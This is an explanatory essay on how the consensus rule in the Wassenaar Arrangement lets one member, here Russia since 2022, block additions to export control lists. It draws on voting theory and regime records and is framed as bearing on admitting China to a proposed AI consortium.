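# How a rival member's veto stalls export control regimes, and what it means for admitting China to an AI consortium

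## What is a consensus-based export control regime, and how did Russia come to be in one?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology. Each member government then requires a licence before anyone exports a listed item. The Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to a Cold War committee that had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. It takes every decision by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. Russia is a founding member. Since 2022 it has blocked additions to the lists, and other members have adopted controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum technology outside the Arrangement. Their experience bears on whether China should be included in an AI consortium, a proposed body through which several states would jointly develop or control the most advanced AI.

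Governments control exports through a control list, which names the items that firms may export only with a licence. Licensing officials consider the item, the buyer and the likely use, and customs officers deal with firms that ship without permission. The hard cases are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. At a Senate hearing in April 2000, William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the US Commerce Department, gave the example of night-vision equipment. The army used it to outmanoeuvre enemies in the dark, and fishermen could order virtually the same thing from a mail-order catalogue (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, 2000).

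A rifle is easy to list because being designed for military use is enough to qualify it. A dual-use item has to be defined by measurable properties such as power, precision or speed, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Evans (2014) argues in *Revising export control lists* that no such definition is objective, and that state experts bargain over it, worrying about both whose security is at risk and whose industry will lose sales.

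A buyer refused by one country can turn to another, so supplier states try to align their export control lists. They do this through four multilateral export control regimes, informal groups that agree on common lists by consensus. *Updating the control lists*, a training script from Expertise France, the French government's agency for technical cooperation, classes all four as voluntary agreements without legal force. Russia belongs to three of them and China to one.

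| Regime | Founded | What its lists cover | Participants | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use items | 48 | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | Not a member | Not a member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction | 35 | Member | Not a member |
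| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 | Member | Not a member |

Wassenaar affects more ordinary commerce than the other three regimes. Few firms depend on exporting technology for nuclear or chemical weapons, but the Wassenaar lists can cover a significant share of an industrial country's exports, so its members find it harder to agree. John Holum, the State Department's senior adviser on arms control, told the senators in 2000 that governments found far more common ground in the other regimes.

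### From COCOM to Wassenaar

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, in 1950 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Its secretariat worked from the US embassy in Paris and never published the lists of controlled technology. Unlike any later regime, COCOM could block individual sales. As Evans explains, a French firm that wanted to sell a controlled computer to China needed both a French licence and COCOM's approval, which any member could veto.

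The members quarrelled for decades over how much the lists should cover. For long stretches American officials wanted to deny the Soviet bloc anything that would strengthen its economy, because they reasoned that military power rests on an economic base. European governments, which had more trade with the East to lose, mostly preferred to cover only technology of direct military value. The committee still held together because its members agreed on who their adversary was.

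That adversary disappeared in 1991. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's chronology, the 17 members agreed on 16 November 1993 to terminate COCOM, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists at home until they had a successor. Witnesses at the Senate hearing six years later still disagreed about who was to blame for COCOM's end. Holum said that America's trading partners would no longer follow its procedures, and that Washington had kept the controls going for as long as it could. Frank Gaffney, president of the Center for Security Policy, a Washington think tank, conceded that the allies wanted COCOM gone, but argued that the Clinton administration had filled senior posts with people hostile to export controls, so no American plea to keep the veto was credible.

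The negotiators of the new body first brought in six countries that had cooperated with COCOM from outside: Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. In September 1995 they welcomed Russia, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The states agreed to establish the Arrangement that December, at Wassenaar in the Netherlands. Russia had therefore joined early enough to help settle the founding rules. The first plenary, in April 1996, had to break off because the states could not reach consensus on everything. They finished in July, with 33 founding members.

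Western governments admitted Russia, the old target of their export controls, partly because they had become more concerned about Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq's arms build-up before the Gulf War had shown them how much a determined buyer could acquire. To stop sales to those countries they needed the suppliers' cooperation, and Russia was a large supplier. They also wanted to help economic and political reform in Russia, which an embargo would have held back. Reinsch counted it among Wassenaar's main successes that Russia and other former Warsaw Pact countries had joined and had committed themselves to effective export controls and an end to destabilising arms sales to Iran. Holum thought it better to have Russia in than out, since it had many of the technologies that the United States wanted to control, but he acknowledged that its membership "makes consensus harder to achieve."

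Others at the hearing thought the drawbacks of including Russia were too great. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired it, understood Russia to be among the members most reluctant to accept stricter rules on notifying sales. Gaffney thought it extremely foolish to expect governments with rogue states as clients to be reliable partners. Holum's case was reasonable in the 1990s, when Russia disagreed with the other members over particular customers. It is much weaker now that Russia's security interests oppose those of most other members, a situation the founders made no provision for in the rules.

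### How an item gets onto the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (reprinted in the secretariat's *Basic Documents*, 2015), commits the participating states, as members are called, to control every item on two lists. The Munitions List had about 300 entries and the Dual-Use List more than 1,000, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates*, a presentation by the head of the secretariat (Griffiths, 2020).

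Only a member government can propose adding an item, such as a new kind of laser, to the control list. Its officials, often after consulting industry, complete a thirteen-section form that covers, among other things, the proposed wording, the technical justification, whether the item is available from non-members and whether governments could control it in practice. Evans quotes a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, in which the proposing government argued that light, battery-operated lasers could make a credible portable weapon for dazzling people at a distance. For a dual-use item, the members also ask whether it is a major or key element of some military capability and whether another regime already controls it.

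Officials usually upload the proposal to a secure network in early March. It then goes to the Experts Group, which does most of the negotiating and, according to Expertise France, meets in April, June and September. Some small states send no one to these sessions, while the United States, Britain and Russia each send ten or more people. Members with doubts can offer counter-proposals, and a technical working group may spend the summer looking for a threshold that every member can accept. The binding vote takes place in September. If a state still objects, the members either reject the proposal or carry it over to the next year. By an unwritten rule, its sponsors must withdraw and rewrite it if it has not passed after three years.

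Text still under consideration after September goes to the General Working Group, which handles policy questions, and then to the annual plenary, which meets for two days in early December and takes all formal decisions. Few people at the plenary have followed the technical talks. A state that cannot approve a change at this point makes a political statement explaining why. According to Evans, the experts see it as part of their job to prevent this by resolving political problems beforehand.

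The new entry has no legal effect in a member state until that state writes it into national law. This is immediate in countries that apply the Wassenaar lists directly, but can take a year or more elsewhere. The European Union merges the dual-use lists of all four regimes into one regulation that applies in every member country. Munitions take longer. The French trainers count five stages, ending with a decree in the first quarter of the second year after the proposal. An entry for software designed for offensive cyber operations, which the plenary approved in December 2019, would have reached French law in early 2021 on that timetable. Such delays can make an entry out of date before it takes effect. Evans notes that in the 1990s the list took around two years to get from proposal to national law, and a computer's performance was likely to double in that time.

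Many proposals fail even when no hostile member blocks them. Evans put the average at roughly 60 proposals a year. Griffiths counted 102 for 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and members agreed to about 52 per cent of them. Any count of what Russia has blocked since the invasion has to be compared with that earlier failure rate of almost half. Blanket vetoes are not new either. Evans mentions in a footnote that several states had vetoed all list changes in a given year to make a larger political point.

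### Two kinds of veto

The witnesses in 2000 said Wassenaar had no veto, and commentators now say Russia has one. Both are right, because they use "veto" to mean different powers.

Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales, as COCOM members could. Under the Initial Elements, the decision to allow or refuse a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". American officials had wanted to keep the veto, and Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that they proposed it repeatedly, in various forms, in 1993 and 1994. The allies rejected it each time because they believed that Washington would use it to enforce its own sanctions, such as those on Iran and Cuba. Reinsch saw an advantage in this outcome, since he doubted that the United States would want Russia to rule on American exports to partners in Asia and the Middle East.

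Each Wassenaar member has a veto over collective decisions, because the participating states reach "all decisions in the framework of this Arrangement" by consensus. This rule covers changes to the lists, the annual budget, new guidelines, the creation of working groups and appointments such as the head of the secretariat. A separate clause applies the same rule to the admission of new members. Russia can block a decision because all 42 members can, including Ukraine, and nothing in the text gives Russia a special veto.

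The effect of an objection depends on what happens if the members decide nothing. The control lists stay as they are by default, because entries generally have no expiry date, so a single member can keep a new item off the lists or an outdated control on them. A few entries are exceptions because they carry a validity note, which sets an expiry date. Members use these notes when they must change a text quickly and have not had time to think through the consequences. Evans found three in force in 2012. A single objection to renewing such an entry could end a control that everyone else wanted to keep.

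Any member may still restrict an item whose listing has been blocked, alone or with others, but some governments have lacked the legal power to do so. Reinsch described occasions when American officials warned an ally about a dangerous shipment of an unlisted item. The ally's officials agreed about the danger but replied that they had no authority to act, because their law let them control only what the regimes had listed. A catch-all provision, which lets a government stop an unlisted item because of its buyer or intended use, fills part of this gap, and by 2000 most American allies had adopted one. But a catch-all works shipment by shipment and depends on somebody knowing about the buyer. In a country whose law covers only listed items, a veto over the list also limits what the government can restrict through its own licensing.

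*General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the current head of the secretariat, described the control lists as a global standard that any country may use. A growing number of non-members have written the lists into their own laws, so an item that never gets listed is likely to be missing from those laws as well.

### What membership binds a state to

The Wassenaar Arrangement legally binds its members to very little. Its Initial Elements are not a treaty, and members carry them out through national legislation and "on the basis of national discretion". Two members can therefore reach different decisions about the same listed item and the same customer. Reinsch said in 2000 that the United States had in recent years approved two five-axis machine tools, which cut complex metal parts, for China, while its Wassenaar partners had approved more than 20. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany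 had also told Washington that they would sell China chipmaking equipment even if the United States would not.

Members mainly owe one another information. They report the licences they refuse for exports to non-members and, for items on two sub-lists of more sensitive technology, the sales they approve. One member's refusal does not oblige another to refuse, but a government that licenses a sensitive item must tell all the members within 60 days if another member has denied an essentially identical transaction in the past three years. When Senator Joseph Lieberman asked what sanctions a member would face for exporting in violation of the agreement, Holum answered that there were none, because the decision belonged to each country.

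Russia's own commitment is looser still. According to a footnote to the clause on control lists, Russia and Ukraine view the list as a "reference list", meant to help select the dual-use goods that matter. France was also named in the footnote but asked the other members to remove its name in 2009. Russia can therefore block additions to a list that, on its own reading, it has not agreed to apply item by item.

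Before admitting a state, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement consider whether it produces arms or industrial equipment, whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference, its non-proliferation record, and whether its export controls are fully effective. Every member must then agree to admit it. In 2000, Reinsch and Holum both hoped that China would qualify one day but said it was nowhere near doing so. China is still not a member. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including Russia and Ukraine.

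Those conditions apply only when a state joins. The Initial Elements contain no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and no clause that ends a state's membership if it stops meeting the criteria. Because all decisions require consensus, removing Russia would, on a plain reading, need Russia's own agreement, as would an amendment to create a power of removal. Members that want to act without Russia can therefore do so only outside the Arrangement's procedures, whether they remain members or leave to form another body.

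## Why can one member stop everything, and why do states accept such a rule?

A rule that requires everyone's agreement protects each member from decisions it opposes, but it also makes agreement harder to reach. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of voting rules on this trade-off. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they consider a person who must choose a rule without knowing which decisions will come up later. That person faces two costs. External costs are the harm that the group's decisions do to members who opposed them. Decision-making costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement, plus the value of the deals they fail to make.

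External costs fall as the rule requires more members to consent, and they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody has to accept a loss. Decision-making costs rise, most steeply near unanimity. Under majority rule, if one member demands too much for its vote, the others can turn to somebody else. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each voter holds "a monopoly of an essential resource", its consent, and can profit from being stubborn. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

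In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where 20 per cent of the nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. An applicant needs the consent of about four-fifths of these neighbours, which is much easier to get than unanimous consent. They also describe decisions, such as changes to property rights, for which a person would sensibly insist on near-unanimity because a hostile decision could do severe damage. Governments deciding what their arms and electronics firms may sell are in a similar position.

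### The arithmetic of unanimity

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure of how easily a voting rule lets a body act in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, republished as a book chapter in 1971). His measure, the power of a collectivity to act, is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that produce a decision. Forty-two members can vote in about 4.4 trillion ways. Under simple majority rule, 44 per cent of those combinations pass a proposal, and under a two-thirds rule about 2 per cent do. Under consensus, the only combination that passes a proposal is the one in which every member votes yes.

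Coleman's measure describes the rules and does not predict behaviour, since real members do not vote by tossing coins. A simple way to get closer to behaviour is to assume that each member independently agrees to a typical proposal with some probability. The chance that a proposal passes is then the product of those probabilities, or *pⁿ* if each of *n* members agrees with probability *p*.

| Members | Chance that each agrees | Chance that a proposal passes |
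|---|---|---|
| 17, as in COCOM at its end | 0.99 | 84% |
| 33, as in Wassenaar at its founding | 0.99 | 72% |
| 42, as in Wassenaar now | 0.99 | 66% |
| 42 | 0.95 | 12% |
| 42, including one rival | 0.99 for 41 members, 0.10 for the rival | 7% |

Adding friendly members lowers the pass rate modestly. A single rival lowers it a lot, as does a small loss of goodwill across the whole membership. A body with only friendly members would need about 270 of them before its pass rate fell to 7 per cent. If blocking a proposal took two objections instead of one, the body with the rival would pass 69 per cent of proposals.

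The same formula yields the 52 per cent pass rate that Griffiths gave for 2019 if each of the 42 members agrees about 98.5 per cent of the time.

### Bargaining, side payments and veto players

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because members often object for the same reason, such as bad drafting. If all the members in the 0.99 example objected to the same 1 per cent of proposals, 99 per cent would pass instead of 66. Sponsors also rewrite proposals to meet objections, which raises the pass rate. They may also hold back proposals they expect a rival to block, so a count of failed proposals may understate the effect of the veto.

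Members can also win consent by compensating those who object. Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Rule of Unanimity*, use the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. The residents could pay a tax that covers the cost of cleaning equipment, and the factory's owners would then have no reason to object to installing it. States can likewise offer money, or they can trade concessions on different issues. A government might accept a control on lasers in return for a looser control on machine tools.

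Such deals depend on the others gaining more than the objector loses. That is doubtful when a control is meant to weaken the objector's armed forces, because the other members' gain is then largely the objector's loss, which leaves them little to offer in exchange for its consent. Linking issues can also make matters worse, because a rival may block an item it does not care about to win a concession elsewhere. The 0.10 in the example is therefore only an illustration, and the true figure would depend on what the rival wanted and what the others could offer.

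In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis looks at what members want instead of how often they agree. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy, so policy can change only if all the veto players prefer the same alternative to the existing one. Adding a veto player never increases the number of such alternatives, and reduces it only if the newcomer would reject a change that all the existing players would accept.

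Suppose that the strictness of a control runs from 0 to 10 and now stands at 2. Forty-one members have ideal levels between 6 and 9, and each prefers whichever level is closer to its ideal. They would all accept any level from 2 to 10. Adding a 42nd member whose ideal is 7 doesn't change that range. If its ideal is 3, the range shrinks to between 2 and 4. If its ideal is 1, the members can't all agree on any change. On this account, the number of members matters less than how far the most distant member's ideal is from the others'.

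### The default outcome

Which side benefits from a deadlock depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the body reaches no decision. *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (Liberty Matters, 2015) distinguishes two rules that people call "unanimity". One allows any number of people who agree on something to go ahead with it, while the other prevents anyone from acting until the whole group has authorised it.

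Export controls have involved both kinds of default.

| Decision | Result if one member objects | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Add an item to the Wassenaar list | The item stays off the common list | Those who want it to flow |
| Remove an item from the Wassenaar list | The control stays | Those who want to withhold it |
| Approve the sale of a listed item under COCOM | The sale does not go ahead | Those who want to withhold it |

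New technology is not on the control list at first, so a veto over additions mostly favours those who sell and buy it. COCOM's veto over individual sales had the opposite effect. The zoning example works like COCOM's rule, because a deadlock leaves the land as it is.

A state can thus use a veto either to help technology spread, by blocking new restrictions, or to hold its competitors back, by blocking permission they need from the body. How dangerous a rival's veto is depends on what the other members may do without the body's approval.

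### Why states accept unanimity

The simplest reason is that governments do not want others to overrule them on matters that affect their security. Political theorists have also defended unanimity as the only rule under which nobody is subject to another's will. Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that this ideal is logically unattainable, because people remain vulnerable to the authority of others under any rule. A veto, for example, protects a member that likes existing policy, but it leaves a member that wants a new control subject to the will of any member that objects.

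A more practical argument starts from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign state to carry out a decision. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, asked which voting rules would survive without outside enforcement. In the 2003 version of their paper, several countries consider a joint action, such as a common tariff, that works only if all of them take part. Each country gets the same benefit, *B*, but the cost is low for some and exceeds *B* for others, and each country knows only its own cost. Before they learn their costs, the countries would usually all do best to agree on some kind of majority rule, if somebody could enforce it.

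Their example has two countries and a benefit of 1 for each. The action costs one country 0.5 and the other 1.2. If both take part, the first gains 0.5 and the second loses 0.2, so together they gain 0.3. But the second country can avoid its loss by refusing, and the only thing that might stop it is the prospect of losing later cooperation. It will go along only if

*C* − *B* ≤ *δU* / (1 − *δ*)

where *C* is its cost, *U* is the average gain per round from cooperating, and *δ* is the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with this one. The left side is what the country saves by refusing now, and the right side is the value of all the future rounds that it would lose.

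Suppose each country is equally likely to have the high or the low cost in any round, and the countries act whenever at least one of them wants to. The average gain is then 0.2 per round, and a reluctant country complies only if *δ* is at least 0.5. If governments are less patient than that, the arrangement breaks down. Unanimity still works, because it never requires a country to act against its own interest, but the average gain is only 0.125 per round, since the countries act only when both want to.

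Raising the required majority, say from 60 to 80 per cent, does not solve the problem, because an outvoted country still gains just as much by defecting. Maggi and Morelli therefore conclude that the best rule that countries will follow is either the ideal majority rule or unanimity, with nothing in between.

They expect unanimity where governments are unstable, decisions are rare, stakes are high, members' interests differ and members have no way of compensating one another. Members with similar interests gain more from cooperating, so an outvoted state has more to lose by walking out. That makes majority rule workable, even though such members would also find it easier to agree unanimously. Wassenaar, with its yearly decisions, sensitive subject matter and lack of sanctions, looks like a body likely to choose unanimity.

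The argument is weaker when one member is a rival. Maggi and Morelli assume that countries start out alike and cannot predict which side they will be on in future questions, and they acknowledge that lasting differences between members would change the results. Majority rule could also be useful in Wassenaar even if Russia did not comply. If the other members outvoted Russia, they would still have a common text that governments whose laws cover only listed items could act on.

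Maggi and Morelli also consider actions that can succeed without everyone. In that case the best arrangement without enforcement is a "coalition of the willing", in which the states that voted yes go ahead if there are enough of them. For an export control, there are enough if they include the main producers of the item.

### Voting rules across international organisations

Consensus is common, but most international organisations do not rely on it. Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and Lundgren cite a count by Blake and Payton of 266 organisations in 2004. Of these, 44 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent required unanimity or consensus, and 18 per cent used weighted voting, which gives some members more votes than others. An informal review, *lit review of some international organisations*, reports that the same researchers found unanimity more common in small bodies and in those concerned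 with security.

The trend over time fits the theory less well. Maggi and Morelli predicted that organisations would move from unanimity to majority rule and never back, and they found it hard to think of a body that had done the reverse. But Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 organisations for *Decision-Making in International Organizations* and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. She argues that this was a move towards greater opacity. If so, states may choose consensus partly to hide who gave way to whom, a motive that has little to do with enforcement.

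The members' political systems do not seem to explain why a body like Wassenaar gives each member a veto. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, compared organisations with more and less democratic memberships. They found that how democratic the members were was related to design only in general-purpose organisations, not in those set up for a specific task.

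Political scientists call it pooling when states give up their vetoes and accept collective decisions by vote. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish it from delegation, in which states hand powers to international officials. Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and Lundgren (2022), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, tested whether pooling helps organisations make decisions. They sampled 30 organisations, half global and half regional, and counted the decisions each one's main body took every year from 1980 to 2011.

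The researchers compared each organisation's output with its own past, because raw counts would have been misleading when the European Union takes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. One index compared a year's output with that of the previous three years, and another with the average of all earlier years. The researchers then estimated the effect of pooling while allowing for fixed differences between organisations, events that affected all of them in a given year, and factors such as the number of members and how differently they voted at the United Nations.

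More pooling was associated with more output in the long run. An increase in the pooling score from 0.12 (the lowest quarter of cases) to 0.37 (the highest quarter) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index. The Lisbon Treaty increased majority voting in the European Union in 2009, which raised the EU's pooling score from 0.22 to 0.27. The researchers' model predicted a rise of 0.05 in the index, and the actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 more decisions.

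In the short term, extending majority voting raised output in organisations that already used it often, but output fell after such a reform in organisations dominated by consensus, such as the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991. The long-term effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out their adjustments for particular years or for particular organisations.

These results support the view that vetoes slow a body down, but they do not measure how much harm a rival's veto does. The study counts decisions without weighting them by importance, and a hundred minor resolutions may matter less than one blocked control. States may also be more willing to give up their vetoes when they already expect to agree. If so, they would have made some of the extra decisions even with vetoes in place.

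### Breadth against depth

If a reluctant member slows everyone down, the founders of an organisation might do better to leave it out at first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* for admitting the most committed states first and the others later, as they become more willing to cooperate. This is meant to ease the trade-off between breadth (the number of members) and depth (how much each does). They tested the argument on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements.

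Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven states, numbered from the most to the least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven join and set a common limit by majority vote, they get the limit that state six prefers. If only the first five join, they get the much stricter limit that state three prefers. A unanimity rule would weaken the eleven-state limit further, because state eleven could refuse any limit stricter than it wanted.

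Gilligan replies that the trade-off arises only if all members must adopt the same policy. If each can have its own target, a reluctant state can make a small cut without the others having to do less. In his example of five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth would emit 2.

| Emissions | Treaty among all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
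| State that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Total pollution is more than a third lower when the reluctant state is included. The three other willing states also do more, because they get something in return from the fifth. Gilligan points to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which let countries have different levels of emissions. Its initial members accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals it covered.

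His result depends on an assumption that favours inclusion. The fifth state would be better off staying outside and enjoying the cleaner air, but in the model it cannot, because the others will not start until every invited state has signed. The model also covers only a single bargain, after which the members keep to it or cheat. It does not cover a body in which the reluctant state can keep blocking new decisions.

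Evidence from trade gives some support to the earlier worry. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, which both work by consensus. Each increased trade among its members most when its membership was smallest, and the effect faded as more countries joined. The study covers only these two organisations, and the countries that joined later may have differed from the founders in other ways.

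Each of the two arguments fits part of an export control regime. Licensing fits Gilligan's model, because each Wassenaar member can decide for itself how strictly to treat a listed item. The control list fits the model of Downs and colleagues, because it is one text for all 42 members. Under consensus, a member that joins late cannot remove existing controls alone, but it can block every addition. If it does, the list covers less and less of what matters as technology changes.

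## What has Russia blocked since 2022, and how far did the regime stall?

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has blocked new Wassenaar controls on quantum technology and, by European accounts, on chipmaking equipment and advanced chips. But the Arrangement still works. Its members changed the control lists every year from 2022 to 2025 and added a few new controls, all of which Russia could have blocked.

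### The lists before the invasion

The Wassenaar Arrangement seems to have begun making fewer changes to its lists before 2022. After a plenary, it publishes a table of the amendments. The *Summary of Changes* (2017) ran to six pages, the *Summary of Changes* (2018) to four and the *Summary of Changes* (2021) to three. Page counts are a crude measure because the tables record trivial edits alongside important ones. The 2018 table, for example, has one row for a deleted full stop and another for a hyphen added to the name of an explosive. Still, if there were few changes in a given year after 2022, that may partly reflect an earlier decline and not only Russian obstruction.

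The only recent year in which the lists did not change was 2020, and the cause was Covid rather than Russia. The pandemic kept the members from holding a regular plenary meeting between December 2019 and the end of 2022, but their experts kept talking, partly by video, and the members agreed on a round of changes in December 2021. Molnár told a conference in August 2026 that the lists are updated annually, and they were updated every year from 2021 to 2025.

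Up to the end of 2021, Russia had no fixed objection to controlling new technology, and it accepted controls on advanced chip technology in the last round before the war. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations updated to reflect multilateral regime changes*, a law firm's note on the American rules, lists several new controls from December 2021. One covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Two cover gallium oxide and diamond, semiconductor materials that can withstand higher voltages than silicon, and a fourth covers a combustion technology for gas turbine engines. The members also added two explosives to the list. Two years earlier they had agreed on controls on emerging technologies, which the United States put into effect through the Bureau of Industry and Security's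 *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020).

### What has passed since

Each year a different country chairs the plenary, and the chair reports the main results in a short public statement. The table below shows every change the chairs named in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) and its statement for 2025.

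| Year | New controls | Other changes | Areas named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updates on high-performance computers, some lasers, submunitions and grenades, aircraft ground equipment, satellite-navigation jammers and inertial measurement equipment; confirmation of three earlier controls | 11 |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Update on high-performance electronic equipment; clarifications on sonar, optical sensors, rocket propulsion, encryption and lawful interception | 7 |
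| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft and their components; technology for producing metal alloy powders | Clarifications on control systems for submersibles, directed energy weapons and coated substrates for chipmaking | 5 |
| 2025 | None named | Updates and clarifications on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites; removal of some temperature sensors and of underwater vision and light systems | 7 |

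These figures are minimums, because the chairs gave examples and may not have listed everything. New controls seem to have slowed. Members adopted at least six in December 2021, after two years of work, and the chairs named five from the next four years. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from more detailed records.

The 2022 round was an early test of Russia's conduct, because governments submit their proposals in early March and the invasion of Ukraine had begun on 24 February. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports 105 proposals that year, about as many as the 102 that Griffiths counted for 2019. If Russia had agreed to only one proposal in ten, like the rival member in the earlier illustration, about seven of the 105 would have passed. The chair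 named eleven areas of change, so Russia probably agreed to a larger share than that, although one proposal may have covered more than one area.

American regulations offer another rough count, because the United States updates its own control list to match each plenary's decisions. It carried out the 2021 decisions in two steps, first introducing the four technologies listed above and then revising 16 entries, according to BakerHostetler's *US Department of Commerce Updates the Commerce Control List*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated* lists 14 entries affected by the 2022 decisions. The 2021 decisions had built up over two years, so 14 entries from a single year do not suggest a collapse.

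The subjects did change, as none of the 14 entries is in the electronics category of the American list. The 2021 decisions had revised two electronics entries, in addition to the new entries for chip materials and design software. The members returned to electronics in 2023, when they adopted new controls on equipment for producing "certain electronic components", but the chair did not say which ones.

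Russia also passed up a chance to weaken the lists in 2022. Three controls, on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools, carried validity notes, so Russia could have let them expire by withholding its consent. Brockmann reports that the members instead removed the notes, which made the controls permanent. Russia's agreement suggests that it was not trying to wreck the regime.

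The members also agreed on other decisions that required consensus. They appointed Molnár to run the secretariat from January 2023. In 2022 they revised a guide to end-user assurances (buyers' promises about how they will use an item) for the first time since 2005. They gave the plenary chair to India for 2023, Italy for 2024, Japan for 2025 and South Korea for 2026. The Netherlands, which wanted Wassenaar to control more chipmaking equipment, took over the Experts Group in 2025 and kept it for a second year.

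The 2025 round looks weaker than its total of seven suggests. It is the only one of the four rounds in which the chair named no new control. He named two removals, both of items that members no longer consider militarily significant. Removals also need Russia's consent, but Russia has less reason to block them than to block new controls.

The Wassenaar Arrangement was due to hold its next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, on its thirtieth anniversary. In late November its *Control Lists* page still showed the December 2025 lists as current, and by 5 December the chair had published no statement on the 2026 outcomes.

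### What Russia stopped

The best-documented veto concerns quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau write in *The multilateral export control regimes*, SIPRI's chapter on 2023, that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum items. They cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. His department helps draft American proposals, so he was in a position to know, but he was also a party to the dispute.

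In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister announced national controls on machines for making advanced chips and said the Netherlands would propose the same controls in Wassenaar. The minister thought consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. This early evidence is a well-informed government's forecast and does not show how Russia responded when the proposal came up.

Later accounts are firmer that Russia blocked additions to the Wassenaar control list. In 2025 the European Union added items to its own list that Wassenaar had not adopted, including quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service described these as technologies that Russia had blocked, according to a summary in the trade journal WorldECR, *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia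 blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the yearbook chapter on 2025, likewise reports that the members failed to agree on "several control list additions due to a Russian veto", and that a growing number of states then adopted controls on items they had discussed in Wassenaar.

Russia did not necessarily veto every item on the EU's extra list, since other members may have had doubts about some of them. The University of Liège (2025) describes the additions as risks on which the regimes could not reach unanimous agreement but which all EU member states endorsed. The EU's next update, in September 2026, again went beyond what Wassenaar had agreed. It covered machines that clean single wafers and equipment for inspecting the patterned masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech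 goods with military potential* (2026). Nobody has published a record of how Wassenaar members divided over this equipment.

The most official statement on the overall effect is in the European Commission's memorandum introducing its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The Commission wrote that the regimes' list changes in 2024 "were restricted in number" because Russia's behaviour had made it difficult to reach agreement. It gave no figure and no earlier year for comparison. It also had a reason to stress the obstruction, because it was explaining why the EU should control items that the regimes had not listed. In their statements, the regimes' chairs named fewer changes for 2024 than for any other year since the invasion, which is at least consistent with the Commission's account.

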